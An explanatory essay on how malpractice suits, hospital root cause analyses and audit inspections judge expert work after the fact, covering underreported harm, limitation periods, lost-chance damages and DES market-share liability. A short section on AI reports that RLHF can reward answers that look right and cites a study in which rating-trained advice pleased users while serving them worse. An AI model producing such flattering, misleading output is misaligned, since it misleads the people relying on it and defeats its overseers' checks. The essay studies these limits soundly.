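# Judging expert work after the fact: malpractice liability, case review and inspection, and whether they can check AI

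## How after-the-fact checks work and what they need

In an after-the-fact check, someone judges an expert's work after it has been delivered, using its results or the records it left behind. Courts do this when a patient sues a doctor, hospital committees when they review a death on the ward, and inspectors when they examine the file of an audit that an accounting firm has already signed. These institutions exist largely because people who rely on expert work often can't judge it at the time.

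Economists call services of this kind credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define them as goods and services where the expert knows more than the customer about the quality the customer needs. A car owner can tell that the car runs again after a repair, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), who trace the idea to work by Darby and Karni in 1973, point out that consumers often cannot verify what they received even after they have consumed and paid for it. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) gives medical and legal advice as classic cases. An investor who reads an auditor's opinion has the same problem, because the investor sees the signed opinion but not the evidence behind it.

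Work is unverifiable here when the person relying on it cannot judge its quality on delivery. Some of it is also long-horizon, meaning that its results show only after a long time or a long chain of later events. A later judgement can make up for this because the outcome may by then be known, and because a second expert can study the records with time and training that the client lacked. The prospect of that judgement may also make the first expert more careful. Economic theory gives this last effect considerable weight. *The information paradox in a monopolist’s credence goods market* (2021) summarises earlier results showing that a market with a single expert seller is efficient and free of fraud if the seller can be held liable for insufficient treatment, even where nobody can verify the quality of the treatment. This result depends heavily on the assumption of liability, which still requires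 somebody to be able to establish afterwards that the treatment was insufficient.

### Suits, case reviews and inspections

The injured patient, or the family, starts a malpractice suit. The usual ground is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care the law requires. Under US law, as *An introduction to medical malpractice in the United States* (2009) sets out, the patient must prove four things:

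- a duty: the doctor owed this patient professional care;
- a breach: the doctor's conduct fell short of that duty;
- causation: the breach brought about the injury;
- damage: the injury led to losses that money can compensate, whether lost income or pain.

*The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* (Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues, 2023) follows such a case from filing to verdict. Each side obtains the medical and billing records, questions the other under oath, and hires expert witnesses to tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done. The patient wins by showing that negligence was more likely than not. Most cases settle before that point because a trial is so expensive for both sides. Only 3–5% of litigated claims against US radiologists reach a verdict (Cannavale, Santoni and colleagues, *Malpractice in Radiology*, 2013). When an insurer pays on a doctor's behalf, the payment is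 generally recorded in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals can consult before they appoint a doctor.

A hospital can also examine its own failures, with no plaintiff involved. The best-known procedure is root cause analysis (RCA), a structured investigation of the conditions that allowed a serious incident. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required one since 1997 after events such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. According to PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety website, a team reconstructs the event from records and interviews, identifies the errors made at the point of care, and then looks for hidden weaknesses in staffing, equipment or management behind them. In one well-known case, a patient underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. A nurse had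 sent the patient down without a consent form, but the investigators looked further and found 17 errors, including a scheduling system that identified patients by name instead of record number. The hospital changed its systems in response. RCAs are meant to lead to such changes, but according to PSNet, many fail to produce lasting ones.

Inspection of finished files doesn't require a plaintiff or an incident. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of the firms that audit listed companies, inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. It picks some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. Under the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors read the auditors' working papers, interview the people who did the work and raise any apparent deficiency with the firm, which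 may reply in writing. The most serious deficiencies, in which the firm signed its opinion without sufficient evidence for it, appear in Part I.A of the published report. Inspectors may refer a matter to the board's enforcement division or to other authorities. Firms also have a reason to fix problems with their quality control, because the PCAOB keeps those criticisms private if the firm remedies them within 12 months.

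### The chain a check has to complete

A check that begins with harm has five steps, and all of them must succeed. Someone must notice the harm and trace it to a particular decision. There must be a standard for how that decision should have been made, and someone competent must apply it. Finally, a consequence or a lesson must reach whoever does the next piece of work. Moderately reliable steps therefore make an unreliable check. If every step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the check would work for only about a third of errors.

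Inspection skips the first two steps. Nobody has to be hurt first, so inspectors can find careless work that happened to turn out well, and they can find it within a year or two rather than after a company collapses. But they can conclude less. The PCAOB warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong, and that inspectors often cannot tell whether they are, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published. An inspection therefore depends much more on the remaining steps, especially on a good record and a standard that fits it.

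### A missed tumour

Suppose a man has a chest X-ray before a routine operation. The radiologist overlooks a small shadow near the root of the left lung and reports that the lungs are clear. Three years later the man falls ill, and a new scan shows cancer.

A patient whose lung cancer was missed on an X-ray will notice the illness but may never notice the error, because people get lung cancer without any medical mistake and the symptoms don't show that an earlier X-ray was misread. Someone has to look at the earlier image to find out. In *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?*, Akyıl, Abalı and colleagues (2025) looked for earlier chest images of 100 newly diagnosed lung cancer patients at an Istanbul hospital. Seventy-six patients had them, and in 30 of those cases the images showed a lesion that nobody had recognised at the time. The average delay was 16 months and the longest was four years.

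The deadline for suing may also have passed. Lavern Wilkinson went to a New York hospital with chest pain in February 2010 and was sent home without instructions for follow-up. The law firm Marshall Dennehey (2018) reports that the radiologist had seen a suspicious mass on her right lung. By the time she learned she had cancer, the state's two-and-a-half-year limit for suing had expired, according to Barclay Damon's *New York Has a New "Discovery Rule" for Medical Malpractice Actions* (2018). She died in 2013. New York has since changed its law so that in missed-cancer cases the period starts when the error is discovered, but ends no later than seven years after the error. Our imaginary patient could have sued in time only under the new rule.

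Brady (2016) observes in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that radiology images survive and anyone can read them again years later, whereas most other medical acts leave much less behind. This makes the harm easier to trace, but finding the image does not settle who failed. Wilkinson's radiologist had seen the mass. In seven of the Istanbul cases, the CT report had mentioned the lesion, but either nobody told the patient or the patient did not come back to discuss it.

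It also does not settle how much harm the failure caused. Under the test of but-for causation, lawyers ask whether the patient would have avoided the harm if the error had not been made. In Istanbul, the tumours that doctors had earlier overlooked averaged 5.7 cm at diagnosis and the others 5.5 cm, a difference that chance could easily explain. This does not show that delay is harmless, because the comparison is between different patients, and Akyıl and colleagues suggest that the overlooked tumours may have been slower-growing. A court needs to know how this man would have fared with treatment three years earlier, which no one observed.

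An after-the-fact check also needs a standard to judge the work against. Courts use the standard of care, the level of skill and care expected of a professional, and have usually based it on what competent colleagues ordinarily do. Even competent radiologists miss abnormalities. Brady cites a day-to-day error rate of 3–5% and quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that a radiologist can examine a film diligently, follow every proper procedure and still miss an abnormality that is apparent in retrospect. On that view, a miss alone doesn't prove a breach. The patient has to show that the radiologist examined the film carelessly, but the film doesn't record how it was examined.

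Whoever applies the standard already knows the outcome. In a 1993 study that Brady cites, reviewers examined the earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer had since been found. Those reading blind identified signs of cancer in 41% of cases, compared with 75% for those who knew of the later findings. An expert witness who sees a shadow on a mammogram at once may do so mainly because they know where to look. Countries also rely on different people to judge whether the standard was met. US lay juries choose between experts paid by the parties, while German courts routinely appoint independent experts, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

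If the man gets this far, his case will probably end in a settlement, which gives the radiologist unclear feedback. Attaluri and colleagues note that insurers sometimes settle regardless of the merits because a trial would cost more, and that a payment made in an institution's name can keep an individual doctor out of the national register. Even clear feedback might change little. Most radiological errors are failures to perceive the abnormality, and telling radiologists to look harder is not much help when they were already looking. Brady reports that the changes to working conditions that researchers have studied, such as shorter hours and fewer interruptions, had a negligible effect on errors.

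### Deterrence and learning

A check can be useful for two reasons. The first is deterrence, which means that people act more carefully because they expect a penalty for errors. Its strength depends on how large and how likely the penalty is. The second is learning what went wrong so that the next patient fares better. The two conflict because the people who know most about an error are usually the ones who made it, and a penalty gives them a reason not to talk about it.

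There is a fair amount of evidence that many do keep quiet. In a regional Italian survey cited in *Medical error disclosure*, up to 31% of healthcare providers said that they did not report errors because of worries about liability. *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, a systematic review, found the same fear in several studies. Some staff were even afraid to apologise, because they thought a court might treat an apology as an admission. Staff in one British study, however, believed that patients judged them more generously when they were open. All of this evidence comes from what people said about their attitudes, which may differ from what they do when a case arises.

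Radiology offers something closer to a test, because departments changed their review rules and could observe the results. Under the older peer review system, a second radiologist re-read a colleague's report and scored any error, and the scores could count in that colleague's assessment. Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues (2020) report in *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* that scoring led to under-reporting and very rarely identified a poor performer. Departments that replaced it with "peer learning", in which colleagues discuss cases without scores, saw more errors reported. More reports don't necessarily mean fewer errors, but they let departments learn from errors that would otherwise have gone unreported.

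Sandborg and colleagues concluded that a hospital should separate the two purposes, and their own children's hospital at Stanford did so. Its specialty committees review around 207 cases a year and attribute nothing to individuals. Separate bodies handle doubts about a particular doctor's competence or behaviour, roughly ten cases a year. Committee members rated the new arrangement 4.2 out of 5 for being nonpunitive. That is encouraging, but the rating comes from people who take part in the process, and the paper gives no figures on whether harm to patients fell.

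US law supports a similar separation by shielding the conclusions of hospital peer review from plaintiffs' lawyers, but this privacy may itself lead patients to sue. *Conditions that influence the impact of malpractice litigation risk on physicians’ behavior* lists the wish to find out what happened and to prevent a repetition among patients' reasons for suing, and internal reviews have the same aims. One of the patients who co-wrote *Patient-informed exploration of the aftermath of a diagnostic problem or mistake* described a lawsuit as a last resort when the mishap would otherwise go unrecognised. The Nordic countries ease this conflict with out-of-court schemes that compensate patients without a finding of fault.

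### Why the question arises for AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare an AI model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that earn higher predicted ratings. This method, or a variant with AI raters, is still common in the final stages of training, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

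Much like a patient or an investor, the rater judges work on delivery and may lack the competence to assess it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that people may mark down a correct answer that they do not fully understand. The opposite mistake, approving a wrong answer, is at least as worrying, because training then rewards whatever looks right. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that, in simulated shopping conversations, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied with the advice but led to purchases that served them worse.

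Some therefore hope to judge AI output later, reasoning that if courts and hospitals can supervise doctors whom patients cannot judge, something similar might work for AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda assumes that a model's output has a true quality that is knowable in principle even when no one can see it immediately, for instance because its consequences turn out plainly good or bad. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists observable consequences among the sources of training signal that could take over where human ratings reach their limit.

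The most serious doubt about after-the-fact checks concerns work whose first visible result could be a disaster. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, discuss hard-to-supervise tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is research into whether a new AI system is safe. They argue that in most fields, later experiments or events expose the mistakes that reviewers missed. But an over-optimistic safety assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error, and the harm that would prompt an after-the-fact check could then be too great to repair.

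## Noticing harm that appears late or not at all

Courts deal only with harm that someone has noticed and decided to pursue, so nobody can tell from court files how much harm they miss. To find out, researchers have to search cases that nobody complained about. The best-known such search is the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered patients discharged from New York hospitals in 1984.

### How often negligent injuries lead to claims

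Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, reviewed 30,121 randomly chosen records from 51 hospitals. Nurses and records analysts screened every file for signs of trouble and passed on about a quarter of them. Two doctors then independently read each of these, looking for adverse events, which are injuries caused by the care rather than the illness. The study counted only injuries that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge. The doctors rated from one to six how sure they were that the care had caused the injury, and then that the care had been negligent. An average of four, meaning "more likely than not", was enough for either finding.

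The reviewers found 280 negligent injuries. This implies about 27,000 among all 2.7 million patients discharged that year, or one for every hundred stays, including almost 6,900 in which the patient died. Some of those patients were so ill that they would have died soon anyway, and the reviewers did not try to estimate how much the injury had shortened their lives.

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the same records against the state's malpractice claims. Eight of the 280 patients had filed a claim. Adjusted for the sampling method, the rate was 1.5%, with a margin of error from zero to 3.2%. The statewide ratio of one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries overstates how often those injuries led to claims, because most of the claims in the sample came from patients who, according to the reviewers, had not suffered a negligent injury.

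New York might have been unusual, since its doctors faced a lot of lawsuits. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the New York study in two states with about half as many claims per doctor. They found 161 negligent injuries in 14,700 records from 1992, and four of those injuries led to a claim. Even for injuries that caused significant or major disability, they estimated the chance of a claim at below 4%.

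Some of these patients did notice that they had been harmed. Studdert and colleagues compared 109 negligently injured Colorado patients who did not claim with 256 people who did. Those who did not claim were on average 19 years older, as well as poorer and less badly hurt. US malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the award, much of which is for lost earnings, so they have little to gain from a pensioner's case. Some elderly patients may also have had trouble recognising that their care had injured them. Hospital records can't show how many patients noticed their injury and how many did not.

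Studies with very different methods agree that most negligently injured patients never file a claim, so Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, considered that finding solid. Baker was much less convinced by the Harvard study's other well-known finding, that most claims have no basis, and other evidence supports this doubt. In *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006), doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims and judged that 61% involved an injury due to error. Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, calculated that negligently injured patients are more than 20 times more likely to claim than other patients. Claims are therefore a fairly informative sign of negligence but far too rare to be the main way of finding it.

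### Harm that hospitals do not record

Hospital staff are better placed than patients to recognise injuries, and hospitals have systems for reporting them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department, tested how much harm these systems record. Investigators had already identified 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. They then asked the hospitals about 266 of these events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and for another 16% the investigators could not tell whether the hospitals had recorded them. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe injuries than temporary ones.

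TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* recounts that staff had not regarded 46% of the missing events as harm, often because they were known complications or side effects. In about a fifth, staff could not separate the harm from the patient's illness. Forgetfulness explains little of the underreporting. Staff's judgments can be reasonable in a single case, since a known side effect can occur without any mistake. But they make these judgments before anyone has investigated, so a complication that happens too often on one ward looks the same as one that nobody could have prevented.

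Hospitals also did little about most of the harm they recorded. Among 48 recorded events for which the investigators had enough information, hospitals looked into 17 and changed something after 11. If those 48 are typical, roughly one harm event in ten led to any change. Hospitals told patients about only a third of the events, and patients who aren't told have less reason to complain or sue.

Hospitals probably capture more patient harm than they used to. The share was 14% in an earlier HHS OIG report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, and 35% in the new one. But the earlier figure covered only incident reporting systems, while the new one also counts other kinds of monitoring, which may explain part of the increase.

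### When the deadline passes before the harm appears

A hospital can record only harm that shows while the patient is there. Barely half of the 1,278 adverse events that Brennan and colleagues identified arose and came to light during the same stay, and a quarter dated from an earlier stay. In one case, a doctor made only a limited examination of the lower bowel of a man with rectal bleeding. He found nothing and kept reassuring the man as the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later, the man entered hospital with colon cancer that had spread to his liver. Diagnostic errors like this one are slow to show and often negligent. Leape (1991), in the Harvard study's second paper, attributed 75% of the injuries from diagnostic mishaps to negligence, compared with 17% of those that occurred during surgery.

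The law adds a deadline, the statute of limitations, which had run out before Lavern Wilkinson learned of her cancer. A discovery rule starts the limitation period when the person discovered the harm and its cause, or reasonably should have. New York has since adopted a rule of this kind for missed cancers. A statute of repose instead sets an absolute cut-off, counted from the defendant's last culpable act, regardless of what anyone knew. Courts can pause a limitation period if extraordinary circumstances kept someone from suing, but not a repose period, as the US Supreme Court explained in a 2014 ruling reproduced by FindLaw.

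Suppose a surgeon makes an error in year 0 and the patient has no sign of harm until year 12.

| Rule | Last year to sue | Can this patient sue? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years from the error | Year 3 | No |
| 3 years from discovery | Year 15 | Yes |
| 3 years from discovery, with a 10-year repose | Year 10 | No |

With the repose period, the claim expires two years before the patient has any reason to make it, however diligent the patient is. Even without it, the discovery date is open to dispute. In a decision published by New York Courts, a woman sued in February 2002 over a drug her mother had taken. Her doctors had treated her for abnormal cervical cells in 1998 and had noted typical effects of the drug in her chart. The court held that the three-year period had begun with those early signs. On the same reasoning, a minor symptom in year 8 could start the surgical patient's three-year period,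 which would then end in year 11, before the serious harm appeared.

The Supreme Court's case, *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), is a real example of the bottom row. According to Justia, an electronics company sold land where it had stored chemicals and was sued over them 24 years later. A federal statute applies the discovery rule to state deadlines for injuries from hazardous substances, but the court held that North Carolina's ten-year statute of repose still applied, so the claim failed. A federal appeals court later decided that this statute of repose did not cover diseases and allowed a different claimant to proceed against the same company, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. Whether someone can sue over late harm may therefore depend on how judges classify the harm.

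Legislators set a cut-off because old evidence is poor and a business cannot easily keep money aside forever for claims that may never come. EU law on defective products also has a cut-off.

Even if a patient sues in time, the doctor's insurance may not cover the claim. Many doctors have claims-made insurance, which covers claims that patients bring while the policy is in force. An occurrence policy instead covers errors made during the policy period, however late the claim comes. If the surgeon had claims-made insurance and retired in year 8, the policy would not cover a suit in year 13 unless the surgeon had also bought "tail" cover for late claims. Claims-made policies spare insurers from pricing harm decades ahead, but they leave the risk of late claims with the doctor or, if the doctor can't pay, with the patient.

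### DES and asbestos

American women took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. Mindy Hymowitz's mother took it in 1954. Hymowitz alleged that it had caused a cancer that appeared in 1979, but New York's deadline for her to sue had passed in December 1975, three years after she came of age, according to the trial court's opinion on the legal database vLex. She could sue only because a 1986 state law revived such claims for one year.

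By then, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly Co*, records had disappeared, memories had faded and witnesses had died, and the mothers generally never knew whose pills they had taken. About 300 companies had made DES, which was unpatented, and they entered and left the market throughout the 24 years it was sold for use in pregnancy. New York's highest court eventually made manufacturers pay according to their share of the market. About 500 other DES suits were pending at the time, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, and the court expected about 800 in total under the revival law.

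The revival law covered only five listed substances, including DES and asbestos. A couple, the Sandbergs, sued over DEN, a drug they described as almost identical to DES. The Second Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, rejected their claim because the law did not cover DEN. A legislature can reopen the courts for a late harm only once enough people have recognised it, so victims of a less familiar harm may get nothing.

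Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. Many workers could still name at least some of the products they had handled, and the obstacle to compensation was more often that the companies behind them could not pay. Johns-Manville, the largest US producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its liabilities has paid most victims only a fraction of the value of their claims. In the DES cases, large drug companies such as Lilly and Upjohn were still in business, but the daughters of women who had taken the drug could not show which company had made the pills.

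### Looking for harm before anyone complains

Institutions can avoid some of these losses if they look for harm themselves. A registry follows everyone who received a certain treatment, so it detects late failures even when nobody complains. *Prospective monitoring improves outcomes of primary total hip replacement* describes one hospital that standardised its hip operations in 1996 but began to follow the patients systematically only in 2003. The researchers credit the monitoring with better results, though a study of this design can't rule out that other changes at the hospital contributed.

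Registries also depend on someone choosing the right outcome to track in advance. A registry of women who took DES would probably have recorded how their pregnancies ended and missed the cancers in their daughters two decades later. Long follow-up costs money every year and loses patients who move away.

Mandatory reporting looks cheaper because staff already know about many injuries, but fear of blame discourages them from reporting. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 events in their own systems and had reported five. Vague definitions of harm may explain some of the gap. They are a less likely explanation in nursing homes, which failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, because such falls are hard to mistake for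 normal care. The inspector general also recommended that Medicare's inspectors prioritize holding hospitals accountable for harm, but closed that recommendation unimplemented in November 2025.

Another way to deal with delay is to measure something that appears early and usually correlates with the later result. For instance, doctors treating diabetes watch haemoglobin A1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, because high values predict complications years later. Sumner (2010), in *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law*, explains that when an insurer pays doctors for the share of patients below 7%, a doctor can earn more by moving five patients from 7.1% to 7% than by helping one difficult patient from 10% to 8%, although the second change prevents far more harm. The doctor can also improve the score by dropping the difficult patient.

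A proxy can mislead even when nobody games it. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, researchers gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Doctors knew that such heartbeats predicted death, so they expected the drugs to save lives. The heartbeats became more regular, but more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo. The researchers discovered this only because they also counted deaths. Anyone who relies on an early measure therefore has to keep checking it against the real outcome in at least some cases, which brings back part of the delay the measure was meant to avoid.

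Sumner proposes to make someone pay for the real outcome instead. If one company sold a patient both health and life insurance, it would lose money whenever bad care killed the patient, whether or not anyone noticed the mistake. The insurer would then have a reason to look for bad care in its own data, and patients would give up the right to sue. This is an attractive way to deal with unnoticed errors, but it remains a proposal. It would also work poorly for harm that neither shortens life nor raises medical costs, and for harm that appears after the patient has changed insurers. Sumner suggests policies that last at least five years, but the harm from DES took much longer than five years to appear.

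Hospitals can also sample finished work at random, as audit inspectors do. In the Harvard study, two teams separately reviewed the same 318 records. One found negligence in 13 and the other in 16, but they agreed on only four. Because the totals were close, reviewing a large sample can give a usable estimate of how common negligence is, but a review is a much weaker basis for accusing a particular doctor.

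Reviewers who sample records can also find only the errors those records show. Baker quotes the Harvard researchers' warning that a hospital file may show excellent treatment of a cancer but no trace of the outpatient doctor who overlooked it. If a rare mistake happens once in 10,000 stays, a sample as large as Harvard's would contain about three cases, too few for reviewers to notice a pattern unless they already suspected one.

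The amount of harm found also depends on how reviewers look. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) found adverse events in 23.6% of admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, whereas the Harvard study had found them in 3.7%. This need not mean that care got worse, because the studies used different methods. The newer study searched the records for "triggers", pieces of information that earlier research had linked to adverse events. Its lead investigator, David Bates, says in CRICO's *Adverse Events Reported in One Quarter of Inpatient Admissions* that electronic tools now allow hospitals to measure harm for all patients, which would remove the need to sample. But triggers are based on harm that researchers already know about, so a hospital that relied on them could still miss a new kind of injury in every patient who had it.

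## Tracing harm to one decision

Once somebody has noticed a harm, a court must decide whether the expert's error caused it. Under the but-for test, the client must show that proper work would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The client therefore recovers full damages if that probability is above 50%, and nothing otherwise.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips accepted that this test makes some defendants pay for damage they did not cause and lets others avoid paying for damage they did cause. He also quoted a Scottish judge on why expert witnesses find the threshold strange. A scientist who thinks something is slightly more probable than not will want to investigate further, but a court must treat it as proved.

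The test is fairly easy to apply when an accident injures a healthy person, but much harder when the client was already in trouble. A cancer patient might have died despite perfect treatment, and a client whose lawyer missed a deadline might have lost the case anyway. Suppose a company is already insolvent when its auditor wrongly approves the accounts. A bank that lent it money afterwards can say it would have refused the loan, but a bank that lent the money a year earlier has to show that a proper audit would have helped it recover more.

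### Two patients and the threshold

In a hypothetical case, two doctors each negligently delay a patient's cancer diagnosis, and damages for a death are $1 million. The first doctor's error cuts the patient's chance of survival from 45% to 15%, and the second's cuts it from 90% to 40%. Both patients die, and no medical test can show whether earlier treatment would have saved either.

Of 100 patients like the first, 55 would die even with proper care, and 85 would die with the error. The error therefore caused 30 of the 85 deaths, or about 35%. That is below the threshold, so the family gets nothing. Of 100 patients like the second, 10 would die even with proper care, and 60 would die with the error. The error caused 50 of those 60 deaths, or about 83%, so the family gets the full $1 million.

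English judges sometimes ask instead whether the error more than doubled the risk, which gives the same answer. The second doctor's error multiplied the risk of death by six, but the first doctor's did not double it, raising it only from 55% to 85%.

Even a patient with good odds of survival can fall below the threshold. *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* (Simons, 2023) gives the example of a delay that raises the risk of death from 30% to 45%. This patient would probably have survived with proper care, but the delay accounts for only a third of the deaths among such patients, so the family could not prove causation.

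### Paying for a lost chance

Many US courts avoid this result by treating the patient's lost chance of survival as a harm in itself. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted this approach in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* in 2008. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama had complained of heartburn and stomach trouble for years. His doctor knew that he had a raised risk of stomach cancer but treated him for reflux from 1995 without ordering the tests that could have found a tumour. A scan revealed one in May 1999, and he died that October.

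The court kept the more-likely-than-not standard but now required the family to prove that the doctor's negligence had probably reduced Matsuyama's chance of survival, even if he would probably have died anyway. The jury then multiplies the full damages for the death by the amount the error reduced the patient's chance. In the first doctor's case the chance fell from 45% to 15%, so the family receives 30% of $1 million, or $300,000. In Matsuyama's case the jury put full damages at $875,000 and his original chance at 37.5%, and awarded $328,125 for the lost chance.

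English law went the other way in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), when the House of Lords ruled against Mr Gregg by three votes to two. According to the law firm CMS, a nine-month delay in treating his lymphoma had cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Lord Nicholls, who would have compensated him, said the question had divided courts throughout the common law world. In the United States, according to Simons, most courts that have considered such cases award partial damages, but a significant minority still award none.

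Simons agrees with partial damages but thinks most courts calculate them wrongly. The patient has died by the time of the trial, so Simons thinks the court should ignore the patients who survived and ask how likely it is that the error caused this death. For the first doctor that probability is 30 out of 85, which gives damages of about $353,000. The table shows what each doctor would pay if every bereaved family among 100 patients sued and proved negligence.

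| Rule | First doctor, per death | First doctor, total | Second doctor, per death | Second doctor, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $60 million |
| Difference in chances | $300,000 | $25.5 million | $500,000 | $30 million |
| Share of deaths caused | $353,000 | $30 million | $833,000 | $50 million |

The first doctor's error caused 30 deaths and the second doctor's caused 50, so only the last rule makes both pay for the harm they did. The $500,000 figure is hypothetical in Massachusetts, where the second family could claim for the death itself. Under the state's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance* (2022), jurors consider a lost chance only if they find that negligence did not cause the death.

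Simons also objects to calling the lost chance an injury. If it were one, anyone a speeding driver endangered could demand payment, even if the driver hit nobody. It would be simpler to admit that courts make an exception to the usual rule of proof because the rule would otherwise protect careless doctors whenever they treat very sick patients.

### How the threshold affects care

*Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1985) used a theoretical model to study how such rules change behaviour. If the probability that someone caused the harm is always below the threshold, that person never pays and has too little reason to take care. The first doctor's error does $300,000 of harm per patient on average, so a $10,000 test that prevented it would be well worth the money, but the threshold rule gives the doctor no financial reason to order it. The second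 doctor's error does $500,000 of harm per patient, but the expected payment is $600,000, which could encourage excessive precautions. That danger is smaller if courts can reliably recognise careful work, because a careful doctor then pays nothing.

Proportional liability corrects both distortions in the model. Each defendant pays the damages multiplied by the probability that they caused the harm, as in the last row of the table. Stremitzer and Tabbach note that under this rule people bear exactly the consequences of falling short of the required care. But this holds only if victims sue. The hospital studies found that only a few percent of negligently injured patients sued, so under either rule the average doctor would still pay far less than the harm they caused.

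A common objection is that the estimates are too unreliable. Matsuyama's case shows how much can depend on them. The family's expert put survival at 30–50% for stage 2 stomach cancer, and the doctor's expert put it at 25–40%. They also had to work out how far the cancer had advanced in 1995, when nobody had looked for it. The jury decided it had been at stage 2. If the jury had chosen stage 1, for which both experts put survival at 60% or more, the family could probably have recovered the full $875,000.

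The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court replied that an estimate of 49% is no more speculative than one of 51% based on equally good evidence. This is a good answer, because the threshold rule relies on the same estimates, and a small mistake near the threshold changes the entire award. With proportional damages, a mistake of five percentage points changes a $1 million claim by $50,000. The threshold rule has an advantage in cases far from 50%, where a rough estimate is enough.

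The cost of small claims is harder to answer. If an error cut the chance of survival from 45% to 43%, the claim would be worth $20,000 under the Massachusetts formula. The family would still need expert testimony about survival rates, and under *Loss of Chance* it isn't enough for the expert to say that the tumour was once smaller and easier to treat. The two sides could easily spend more on experts than the claim was worth. Many courts allow lost-chance claims only for serious harms such as death or paralysis, but this doesn't exclude claims for a tiny reduction in the chance of survival.

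### A trial within a trial

A lawyer who misses a filing deadline has made a mistake, but the client has lost nothing if the case was hopeless. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, says courts must ask whether the client should have obtained a better result without the error. US courts usually answer this through a "trial within a trial". As the American Bar Association explains, the court hearing the malpractice claim decides both whether the lawyer was negligent and how the original case would have ended.

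The client therefore has to present the lost case to the new court. The client's former lawyer now has good reason to argue that the client would have lost anyway. Witnesses may have died or forgotten what they saw, and experts have to reconstruct evidence that the first court never heard. If the original claim was worth $1 million and had a 40% chance of success, the client gets nothing, even though the opponent might have paid a good deal to settle it. If the chance was 60%, the client gets the full $1 million.

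Business deals are even harder to reconstruct because there was never going to be a trial. In a dispute over legal work on a contract, the California Court of Appeal (2001) held that the clients didn't have to prove that the other side would have offered better terms. In *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the Supreme Court of California rejected this and required but-for causation for deals as well, so clients have to show that the other side would have agreed to something better or that they would have done better without a deal.

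The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a similar problem when clients settle a lawsuit and then claim that a competent lawyer would have got them more. Doctors can consult survival rates from large numbers of patients, but nobody has comparable figures for what a particular opponent would have paid. This difference helps explain why the Massachusetts court limited its lost-chance rule to medicine, where it expected reliable evidence about the odds to be easier to find.

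### When nobody knows who did it

Sometimes the victim can show that a careless act caused the harm but not whose act it was. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired toward a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. He could not prove which hunter had fired it. The California court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that the other had caused it.

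The Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved far more possible culprits. Judith Sindell, like other daughters of women who took DES, could not show which company had made the pills, and neither could the drug companies. The court put the number of manufacturers at about 200, and only five were parties to the appeal. It refused to make those five pay all the damages, since the company that made the pills might not be among them.

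The court decided that if Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug DES, each should pay according to its share of the market. A company with 20% of sales would pay $200,000 of a $1 million judgment, unless it could show that it had not made the pills. One company had already left the case by proving that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

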